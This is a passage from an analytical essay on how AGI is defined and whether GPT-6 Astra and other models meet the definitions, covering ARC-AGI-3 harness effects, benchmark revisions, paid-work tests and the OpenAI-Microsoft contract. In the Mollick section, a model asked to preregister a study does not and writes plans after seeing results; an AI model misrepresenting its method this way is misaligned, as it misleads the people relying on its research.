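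*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculates the published scores with a series of increasingly strict means. GPT-5 gets 58% on the ordinary average (a point more than in the table above) and 16% on the geometric mean. Strictly, the geometric mean should be zero because one of the ten scores is zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a million times smaller would have reduced the 16% to about 4%. The choice of number also affects Fourati's preferred measure, which averages over the whole series and gives GPT-5 24%.

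The geometric mean can also exaggerate progress. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its true geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%. A memory score of 30% is still rather poor, so it is hard to believe that this change alone amounts to half of general intelligence.

In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to people with neurological deficits such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. He does not think such a deficit stops someone from being generally intelligent. Yet a geometric mean would give a score of zero to a brilliant person who could form no new memories. It may be better to choose the calculation to suit the purpose. The average is reasonable for tracking progress from year to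 year, but anyone thinking of handing a whole job to a system should look at its lowest scores first.

### The argument that general intelligence is already here

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig needed no such scores to conclude that language models were general. Their argument, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, has roughly three steps:

1. Earlier AI systems did one task each, whereas language models can do many, including some that nobody trained them for.
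2. A machine is general because of the range of things it can do, even if it does many of them badly.
3. Language models are therefore already general, and later ones will only be better at it.

They support the second step with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. It was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but historians recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it with loops and conditions. The comparison is only partly convincing, because generality is close to a yes-or-no property in computers but seems to be a matter of degree in language models. With enough time and memory, ENIAC could in principle have carried out any calculation a modern computer can, but more time would not have enabled GPT-4 to do everything that Astra does.

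Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made a more demanding argument in the journal Nature that February. The four of them, two of whom are philosophers, require a high level of ability as well as breadth. Their case runs as follows:

1. Humans have general intelligence, although no individual knows everything or can do everything.
2. General intelligence requires breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (real competence in them). It does not require perfection, a body, autonomy or a mind that works like ours.
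3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines the same way.
4. The best language models converse like people and perform like experts in several fields.
5. So if individual humans have general intelligence, these models have it too.

In an account for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes three tiers of evidence behind the fourth step. The first is ordinary conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier is expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads. The third is revolutionary science, which hardly any humans achieve. Chen and colleagues think the models have reached the first two tiers and that nobody should demand the third.

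Chen and colleagues also reply to many objections. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. Some object that models act only when asked, and they answer that the Oracle of Delphi did too. They also accept that models need far more examples than children do, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a single year. With this last reply they in effect reject Chollet's definition, under which the one-year master is more intelligent. They are entitled to reject it, but the chess example will not persuade somebody who accepts it.

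### The reply: task performance is not intelligence

Nature then printed a short letter in response, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, and its authors put a longer version online. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue this way:

1. AGI has historically meant robust, flexible competence, including in unfamiliar situations.
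2. Benchmarks test narrow abilities under controlled conditions, and developers can train models for them, so high scores are weak evidence of that competence.
3. Different processes can produce the same answers, so a model that answers like a person may not have a person's abilities.
4. Outside the tests, models remain unreliable and have had modest economic effects.
5. Chen and colleagues have therefore not shown that AGI exists, and can say that it does only by weakening the term.

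Benchmark results can mislead. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting gullible judges, and the same weakness limits what can be concluded from judges taking GPT-4.5 for human 73% of the time. The olympiad results are harder to dismiss because organisers set new problems every year, so a model cannot have memorised the answers, even if it has practised on thousands of similar problems. *Defining Intelligence* draws a related distinction from psychological testing and concludes that current evidence points to artificial achievement and expertise rather than artificial intelligence.

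Quattrociocchi and colleagues give two examples to support the claim about different processes. Pigeons can learn to tell whether a photograph has people in it, even if they haven't seen it before, but this does not show that they reason flexibly. And when people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, their final ratings often agreed, but where there was little evidence, the people tended to hedge and the models gave confident answers. The researchers found this difference by looking at behaviour more closely, though, which seems to be a reason to use more and better tests, and Chen and colleagues could accept that.

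In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin defends the stronger view that no behaviour could be enough to establish intelligence. A large enough table of stored answers could handle any typed conversation without being intelligent, so good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. But such a table might have to be bigger than the visible universe, so the example doesn't show that good answers are poor evidence about machines we can build. Maudlin's more useful point is that a shopper who normally recognises fruit at a glance should look more carefully after learning that the shop also sells convincing fakes. Likewise, knowing that engineers trained a model to sound like people is a reason to test it harder than one would test a stranger.

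In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter to show what AGI has always meant, but Legg and Hutter's definition puts no limits on how an agent works inside. An agent that earned high rewards across enough environments would be intelligent by that definition even if it worked entirely by statistical approximation. Marcus also co-wrote the ten-domain definition with 32 others, and under that definition a system becomes AGI by doing well enough on tests.

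Quattrociocchi and colleagues' economic evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. Firms can be slow to make use of a capable system, so these figures are a poor measure of how capable it is. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves object to defining AGI in economic terms.

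Chen and colleagues have a more serious problem with their informal starting definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do." They later dismiss the requirement that such a system have a body as a bias towards humans. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that their own definition was about humans from the start. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes them for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

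Almost anyone can learn a colleague's preferences over several months and act on them without a reminder. This is a cognitive task, but GPT-5, released six months before the essay by Chen and colleagues, scored zero on the kind of memory it requires. Chen and colleagues make a good case that language models have broad abilities, many at a high level, but their evidence of expert performance does not settle whether the models can do almost everything on the list.

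### Who moved the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. In *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), Chen and colleagues criticise sceptics who respond to every AI success by predicting failure at a slightly harder task, which they call "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism." Quattrociocchi and colleagues say enthusiasts have lowered the standard, partly for commercial reasons. One way to check these accusations is to compare what people demand now with what they, or the people they cite, wrote before the systems existed.

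Some sceptics have clearly changed their standard, perhaps for good reasons. They once said that passing the Turing test would settle the question of machine intelligence, and now they call it a parlour trick. But Turing did not set a standard for AGI. Kenny Easwaran notes on Daily Nous that Turing's 1950 paper asks whether machines can think and hardly uses the word "intelligence" after the title.

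The ARC-AGI puzzles are a less clear case. Chollet's group introduced a second version after systems had beaten the first by using enormous amounts of computing power. His definition of intelligence stayed the same, so the new version changed only how it is tested. Still, Aguilera Briones points out that scores on the two versions are not comparable, which makes it harder to tell how much the systems have improved.

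Quattrociocchi and colleagues' standard, "robust, flexible competence", has no pass mark, so nobody could show that a system had met it or that they had changed it. Marcus is easier to check because the definition he signed in 2025 has a stated target of 100%. If a system reaches that target, we will see whether he accepts the result.

People who say AGI already exists use less demanding definitions than Gubrud's of 1997 in at least one respect. Gubrud required a system that could stand in for a human mind in almost any operation, and a model that responds only when prompted and keeps no memory of earlier conversations does not obviously qualify. Chen and colleagues require less than this, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig require less still. But in their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat economic definitions as a recent dilution of the term, although Gubrud's definition, the earliest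 known, was already about replacing people at work.

### A contested word with clear cases

Aguilera Briones doubts that more evidence about what models can do will end the dispute. The philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term "essentially contested concepts" for concepts such as "art" and "democracy", over which competent speakers disagree indefinitely. They disagree because people use these words to praise as well as describe. Calling a country a democracy partly expresses approval of it, so people with different values will apply the word differently even when they know the same facts. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) had already argued similarly that defining AGI means deciding both what a machine can do and what counts as doing well.

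Aguilera Briones says only that AGI shares several features with Gallie's "essentially contested concepts": it is a term of approval, it has many parts, new cases keep changing how people use it, and rival users know that they use it differently. Gallie also required rival users to recognise a common example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do for AGI. Some researchers go further and urge the field to drop AGI as a goal, as in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

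Aguilera Briones instead proposes a procedure for judging definitions before anyone applies them to a system. The assessor gives a definition a low, partial or high mark on each of five questions:

- Could competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
- Does it require breadth, over a range of tasks that nobody can change after seeing the results?
- Is it clear about whether the system must act autonomously?
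- Does it specify what the system must match, for example which humans?
- Will the same rule mean the same thing in a few years' time?

The assessor then records who wrote the definition, who gains if a system meets it, who decides whether one has, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. There is deliberately no total score. These are the marks that Aguilera Briones gave:

| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
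|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

As an example, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against each definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the definition in the top row could support the claim. The result under the charter's definition was unclear without evidence about jobs, and the other three definitions did not support the claim. According to this analysis, the claim uses the ten-domain definition's comparison with a well-educated adult but omits its requirement that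 the system match the adult in all ten domains.

Chen and colleagues say in their essay that general intelligence does not require autonomy. They are much vaguer about which people a system must match. They count children, average adults and Einstein as generally intelligent, and a system could match a child long before it matched a well-educated adult.

The procedure is so far untested. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, gave the marks and wrote the sample claim, and acknowledges that other people need to try it. Two assessors might easily disagree about whether the charter deserves "partial" or "low" for testability. The questions are probably more valuable than the marks, because anyone who announces AGI would have to answer them with details that Huang and Brockman left out.

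People can disagree endlessly about the boundaries of an essentially contested concept and still agree about many of the things it covers. Critics who disagree about whether a urinal in a gallery is art still agree that the Mona Lisa is. Chen and colleagues similarly say that general intelligence has no sharp threshold, but that humans plainly have it and a pocket calculator plainly lacks it. Deep Blue also clearly lacks it, since it meets none of the researchers' four definitions.

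It is also easy to imagine a system that would clearly count as AGI. It would score 100% in all ten domains, match skilled adults at a wide range of tasks, learn new ones as quickly as people do, and be able to take over most jobs without supervision. A few philosophers might still object to how it worked inside, but other people would have little left to dispute. Evidence therefore still matters, even if "AGI" never gets an agreed definition. For example, a model that gains the ability to retain information from one day to the next moves closer to this clear case under several definitions at once.

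## Testing one arrival claim: GPT-6 Astra

Brockman did not claim that Astra was as clear a case as that. His remarks at the launch on 3 September 2026 varied in strength. The mildest was that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman once expected AGI to come in one big moment and now thinks it has come in bits and pieces. Brockman also said that in a couple of years people would look back and date AGI to about this time, and possibly to this model. Tech Trenches quotes his strongest remark, in which he spoke only for himself: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

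OpenAI did not formally declare that it had built AGI. When someone at the briefing asked Brockman whether the company was declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to Siegler. Business Standard points out that the launch materials don't contain the claim either. Although nobody can test a spiritual concept, we can still ask what evidence supports the claim that "we're there."

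Brockman pointed to Astra's ability to operate a computer and to its test results. On launch day he posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated," meaning that scores had almost no room left to rise. He never set out an argument step by step, but the implied one seems to be:

1. Astra has record scores on very hard tests.
2. Those tests measure general ability.
3. So Astra has general intelligence.

To support a claim about AGI, a test has to compare Astra with people and be broad enough to measure general ability. A record alone is not enough, since chess programs set records throughout the 1980s and still lost to the world champion. ARC-AGI-3 is Brockman's best evidence on how Astra compares with people, because its designers built that comparison into the scoring.

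### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are small games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. Players have to work out by trial and error what each action does, which object they control and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games with 183 levels in total, plus two sets of 55 games that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, keeps private. The foundation used one of these private sets for Astra's official scores.

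The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it takes. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An agent that matches the baseline gets full credit for the level. If it takes more actions, its credit is the square of the ratio of the baseline to its own count. An agent that needs 40 actions on a level with a baseline of 20 gets (20/40)², or 25% of the credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) uses this example to show how harshly the formula penalizes aimless exploration. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

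This makes the percentages easy to misread as the share of games the agent completed. An agent that finished every level but used 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that some people solved each game, not that every person solved them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but if the estimate is roughly right, a score of 60% is better than a typical person's.

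*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best AI systems scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Less than six months later, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admits that it had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games, which turned out to be wrong.

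### One model, two scores

The difference between Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, lies mostly in what the model could remember.

In July, OpenAI said that ARC Prize's standard harness had discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest part.

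The provider's harness uses two features that OpenAI offers to developers. One keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other summarises a session that becomes too long instead of cutting off its beginning. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
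|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning hardly helped Astra when its memory was intact, but usually helped a good deal when it wasn't. Oddly, though, Astra did better without memory when it used no reasoning than when it used low reasoning. It made up for some of the lost memory by writing itself notes in a shorthand it had invented, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms in a game. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes, but none as dense and precise.

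Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's launch table also puts the two figures in the same row, with a footnote about Astra's harness, but Sol got its score in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had mistakenly compared 99.9% with 7.8%. Sol's score on the public games also rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning.

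OpenAI has a good case that its harness is the fairer test of the product. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex both keep a model's reasoning, so the standard harness tests Astra under conditions few customers will encounter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes OpenAI's harness as inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW notes that it relies on documented features any developer can use. OpenAI also says the two settings were not aimed at this benchmark.

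ARC Prize argues that the standard harness makes the ranking fair because every company's model gets the same minimal interface, which is a sound reason to use it. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is harder to accept, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking, and people who forgot their plans after every move would presumably do much worse.

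So 99.9% seems to be the more relevant score for judging whether Astra learns these games as well as people do. This favours Brockman, but the model achieved that score together with its memory software. Better software helps other models too. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Any argument for AGI based on ARC-AGI-3 would therefore also count in favour of Opus 5.

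People are also still much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if that covers one pass through the 55 games. This difference matters if AGI is defined by economically valuable work, though it may not matter if AGI is defined by learning.

### Why the foundation did not call it AGI

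ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but made clear in the same post that it was not calling the model AGI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, thinks there is not yet enough evidence to use the term. ARC Prize's games are more orderly than real life because their rules and goals are fixed, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

ARC Prize says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, so the harder test it is already planning need not mean it is moving the goalposts. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Knoop thinks the main remaining gap is invention, the ability to come up with new concepts and research programmes, and that ARC-AGI-4 will concentrate on it. ARC Prize's definition of AGI is also much wider than ARC-AGI-3. It requires a system to acquire any skill a human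 can, as efficiently as a human can, and a person who picks up unfamiliar video games very quickly may still be slow to learn nursing or German.

The result therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Brockman's. A system that failed ARC-AGI-3 badly with its memory intact would have fallen short of ARC Prize's definition, and Astra no longer faces that objection. Walsh similarly says in Information Age that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which he considers a very specific part of AGI. He doubts there will ever be a single test for the whole.

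### The other records

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Sol had scored 83.0% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 87.8%. Astra has also contributed to new mathematics. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. That result is hard to dismiss as memorisation because there was no existing proof to memorise.

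As GPT-5's uneven scores suggested, though, mathematical ability is a poor guide to general ability in these models. OpenAI says Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. But the same model scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's puzzle games, and even with OpenAI's own harness it scored below the company's estimate for an average person.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have seen the older flaws during training, so it built another version from flaws published between June and August 2026. On this version Astra's score fell to 39.0%, and Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so the drop does not measure how much Astra had memorised.

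Even the first premise of the argument is only partly true. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers a wide range of academic subjects, against 65.0% for Fable 5.1. It also trailed Fable 5.1 on an index that combines many tests. Astra's records were mostly in particular fields. These two measures are among the broadest, so they matter most for a claim about general intelligence.

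Brockman thought computer use was particularly important. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can operate ordinary software, Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 70.2% for Opus 5 and 65.7% for Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, and Sol took about 75. This is useful progress, mainly in speed. On AutomationBench, which consists of business workflows with many steps, Astra more than doubled Sol's score but still reached only 41.4%, so an office could not leave it to finish such workflows unsupervised.

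### The flat index

The combined index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. On the version in use at launch, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9. TNW and Live Science both reported that Astra had made no progress on the index, which seemed at odds with OpenAI's talk of a new generation of intelligence.

That result changed when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index immediately after the launch, with harder tasks and more private test questions. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 53 points, six more than Sol and level with Fable 5.1, at about 40% of Fable's cost per task. The totals on the two versions are not comparable, but the gaps between models are informative. Astra had not changed in those few days, so the new questions showed a difference that the old ones did not. A critic who still cites the flat index is relying on an outdated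 result, although the rebuilt index only ranks Astra as a joint leader and has no score that represents human level.

The individual test results are more informative than the total score. Astra improved from 40% to 59% on a test of work in a computer terminal. It also did better on AA-Briefcase, in which models work on projects that would last several weeks and involve thousands of files, though the presentation of its work got worse. Live Science also reports that Astra scored lower than Sol in customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents.

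Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for Sol. The rate is roughly how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer correctly. OpenAI's own hallucination benchmark gives Astra 4.2%. The two tests measure different things, but someone who saw only OpenAI's number might think the problem was nearly solved. Artificial Analysis's result suggests that Astra's answers would still need a lot of checking.

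### The figures that changed after publication

OpenAI changed some of its launch figures within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and is now back at 87.8% on OpenAI's page. Sol's score on the newer ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, then returned to 5.5%. Some of the changes helped Anthropic, whose models gained one or two points on a health benchmark.

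Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, suspect "benchmaxxing," which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complain that Astra's system card gives hardly any details about the hallucination benchmark and omits the number of test items. OpenAI says it was correcting the figures to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who works on benchmarks, finds such late changes unsurprising but would like companies to say what they changed.

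One change between the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch and the published version was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which rose from 98.6% to 99.9%. ARC Prize's results probably explain this. In the provider's harness, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI says on the page that it reports the highest score at any effort level, so it seems to have replaced one genuine result with a better one.

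Choosing the best of several results inflates a score. If six runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest will on average be about 1.3 points above the true level. That difference matters when two companies' scores are close, but it is much too small to explain a rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, or to make a system that is far from AGI seem to have reached it.

### Tests of paid work

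The charter defines AGI in terms of work, so the most relevant tests use work that people are paid to do. In GDPval, OpenAI's own test of this kind, experienced professionals write tasks based on their jobs, and each task calls for a document, spreadsheet or similar product. Other professionals then compare a model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. A high score would mean that the professionals often judged the model's work to be at least as good.

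OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's launch but has since released a partial figure. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal version with longer projects from fields such as consulting and finance. OpenAI must therefore have a score for GPT-6 Astra on this version, but readers cannot tell from the gap between the two models whether either outperforms a professional.

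Artificial Analysis has adapted the original GDPval tasks into a test called GDPval-AA, which ranks models using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Astra scored about 45 points below Sol. By the usual Elo formula, 1/(1 + 10^(45/400)), Astra's work would beat Sol's in about 44% of comparisons. This is a small step backwards on the test closest to the charter's wording.

The likely reason for the drop is that Astra did less work. It took 24 turns (rounds of thinking and acting) per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. It may have stopped once the work was good enough. If so, the drop is partly due to habit rather than ability, and OpenAI could correct that habit with further training. On AA-Briefcase, where projects are much longer, Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol, which by the same formula means winning about 63% of comparisons.

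The Remote Labor Index, released by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, is a stricter test. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in areas such as product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

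That figure predates Astra by almost a year, so it doesn't show how Astra would do. A critic could have cited scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, but by September those scores were no longer evidence of what the best systems could do. The index's design is more useful here than its old scores. It tests whole projects, and it has a human standard that OpenAI's launch results on AutomationBench and OSWorld lack. But freelance projects done at a computer are only a small part of economically valuable work, so even a high score would not settle whether the arrival claim is true.

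### What the critics concede

OpenAI published dozens of scores for Astra, so Marcus's complaint that Huang offered no evidence would be unfair if applied to OpenAI. Most critics of Brockman's claim accept the scores, or at least agree that Astra is much better than its predecessors, but object to his conclusion.

Johnson grants that Astra may have "remarkable new capabilities," but she objects to inferring a new category of intelligence from particular tests. She also questions the charter's standard. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and she asks why general intelligence should depend on any of these. The objection is reasonable, but OpenAI chose that standard, so it is fair to ask whether Astra meets it even if a better one exists.

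Tech Trenches, one of the harshest critics, says Astra might be the best model anyone has released. But the blogger, a software engineer, still has to catch the small details that decide whether a fix works, and proposes a simple test: can I delegate the work and verify the result? The post reports one person's experience and describes no systematic trial of Astra, but it draws attention to how much checking the work needs afterwards, which the launch scores barely measure.

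Bauschard, who writes about education, calls Astra "proto-AGI." He thinks the AGI label goes beyond the public evidence, but that dismissing the model as hype ignores a real change in the work AI can do. He also defends using memory software, arguing that people rely on notebooks and calculators too.

Walsh's prediction about the eight-year-old is more vulnerable than the other objections. He gave Information Age no example of a trivial task that Astra would fail. Half a year earlier, he could have cited the ARC-AGI-3 games, which ordinary people solved without training and every leading model failed. He may well be right that other such tasks exist, but he will have to find them, and his prediction becomes less convincing each time models succeed at a well-known example.

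### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

The most careful recent case that a system is close to AGI concerns a different model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried the model before its release and described the results on his blog, One Useful Thing. He defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that can be done with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he says, most actual jobs. He concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, or what he calls jagged AGI.

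Mollick gave Fable some unusual jobs, such as turning a small USB keyboard into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for this, so Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first try. He also told it to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need only 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned parks and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick stopped it before it could try to run the business. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

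For the academic paper, Fable chose an unsolved question about entrepreneurship, found data and estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thinks the design is clever and the result close to a real contribution, but no human has fully checked the findings. The paper is also 182 pages long, because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Mollick had asked it to preregister the study by publishing its plan before seeing the results. It did not, and it wrote some of the plans after seeing earlier results.

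Mollick says the remaining gaps now have more to do with taste and judgement than with simple errors. When he asked for an enjoyable version of a famously hard literature course, the model first produced an accurate but joyless website and then a children's game with bells. It could fix each problem in minutes once he pointed it out, but it did not detect either one on its own.

His examples support "almost" rather well, but not much more, even under his own definition, which requires the standard of most human experts. He compares the business plan with the work of MBA students and says the paper is better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. He makes a direct comparison with an expert only for the short film he had the model make with code. He also chose the tasks himself, and no humans competed. A fairer trial would give experts and the model the same jobs and have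 judges compare the results without knowing who made them.

Still, unlike Brockman, Mollick states a definition, describes what he asked for and reports what went wrong, so readers who disagree with him can see exactly where.

### Astra under each definition

The table tests GPT-6 Astra against the definitions from the earlier sections. OpenAI has since replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* marks it as superseded, but we use the older model because Brockman had it in mind and its public results are more detailed. "Untestable" means that the definition lacks an agreed test or pass mark, or that the necessary results are missing.

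Astra's two clear passes give Brockman little support. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, or Chen and colleagues are, Astra is AGI, but so were several earlier models, and the AGI era began some time before OpenAI welcomed reporters to it. To defend his suggestion that AGI arrived around when Astra did, Brockman would need a definition that Astra meets and Sol does not, and none of the definitions below clearly meets that requirement.

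| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, read leniently | Untestable for now | The launch results do not compare Astra with people across a broad range of paid tasks |
| OpenAI's charter, read strictly | No | It cannot do most physical work, and it scored 41.4% on business workflows |
| Brockman's jagged AGI | Probably no | Almost any intellectual task on a computer should include many of the workflows it failed |
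| Hassabis's full range of human cognition | No | He requires consistency, and Astra is very uneven |
| Huang's billion-dollar company | No | The company is still hypothetical |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Untestable | Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and it has no pass mark |
| Chollet's and ARC Prize's efficient learning | Untestable as a whole | Astra matched people at unfamiliar games, but the definition covers any human skill |
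| "Competent AGI" in *Levels of AGI* | Untestable | The scheme has no agreed set of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | No, for the model alone | Full marks require hearing, and Astra accepts only text and images |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's generality | Yes | Astra can do a very wide range of tasks, as earlier language models could |
| Chen and colleagues' breadth and depth | Yes | They accept expert performance in several fields and do not require autonomy |

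## What companies gain from AGI claims, and the case against AGI as a goal

Critics often say that companies talk about AGI because it pays. Until April 2026, that was literally possible under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, because OpenAI stood to gain and Microsoft stood to lose if OpenAI had built AGI. Brockman was referring to this agreement when he told reporters that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

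### The contract with Microsoft

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, selling OpenAI's models through Azure. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a reprinted Financial Times report, describes the "AGI clause" in their agreement. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created AGI, defined almost exactly as in OpenAI's charter. This gave OpenAI a reason to read the charter leniently and declare AGI early, and Microsoft a reason to read it strictly and deny for as long as possible that AGI had been reached.

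In December 2024, the press reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more definite test in 2023. According to the wording quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that "can generate at least $100 billion in profits." This helped Microsoft, since few companies have ever made that much in a year. OpenAI still had a reason to declare AGI, but it would have had to argue that its systems met the profit threshold, and perhaps about whether "can generate" required profits already earned. The threshold is a poor measure of intelligence, since a simple program for placing advertisements could meet it by selling enough of them, and a highly intelligent system would miss it if OpenAI gave the system away.

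OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft on 28 October 2025, which require a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft can now use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end that access. But verification would still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other software developers. Verification before the end of 2030 would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

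OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue. OpenAI still gained from a finding of AGI and Microsoft still lost, but neither could decide alone whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft's interests were also slightly mixed, because it owned about 27% of OpenAI and so benefited from anything that made OpenAI more valuable. And until OpenAI declared AGI, the agreement limited how much computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology.

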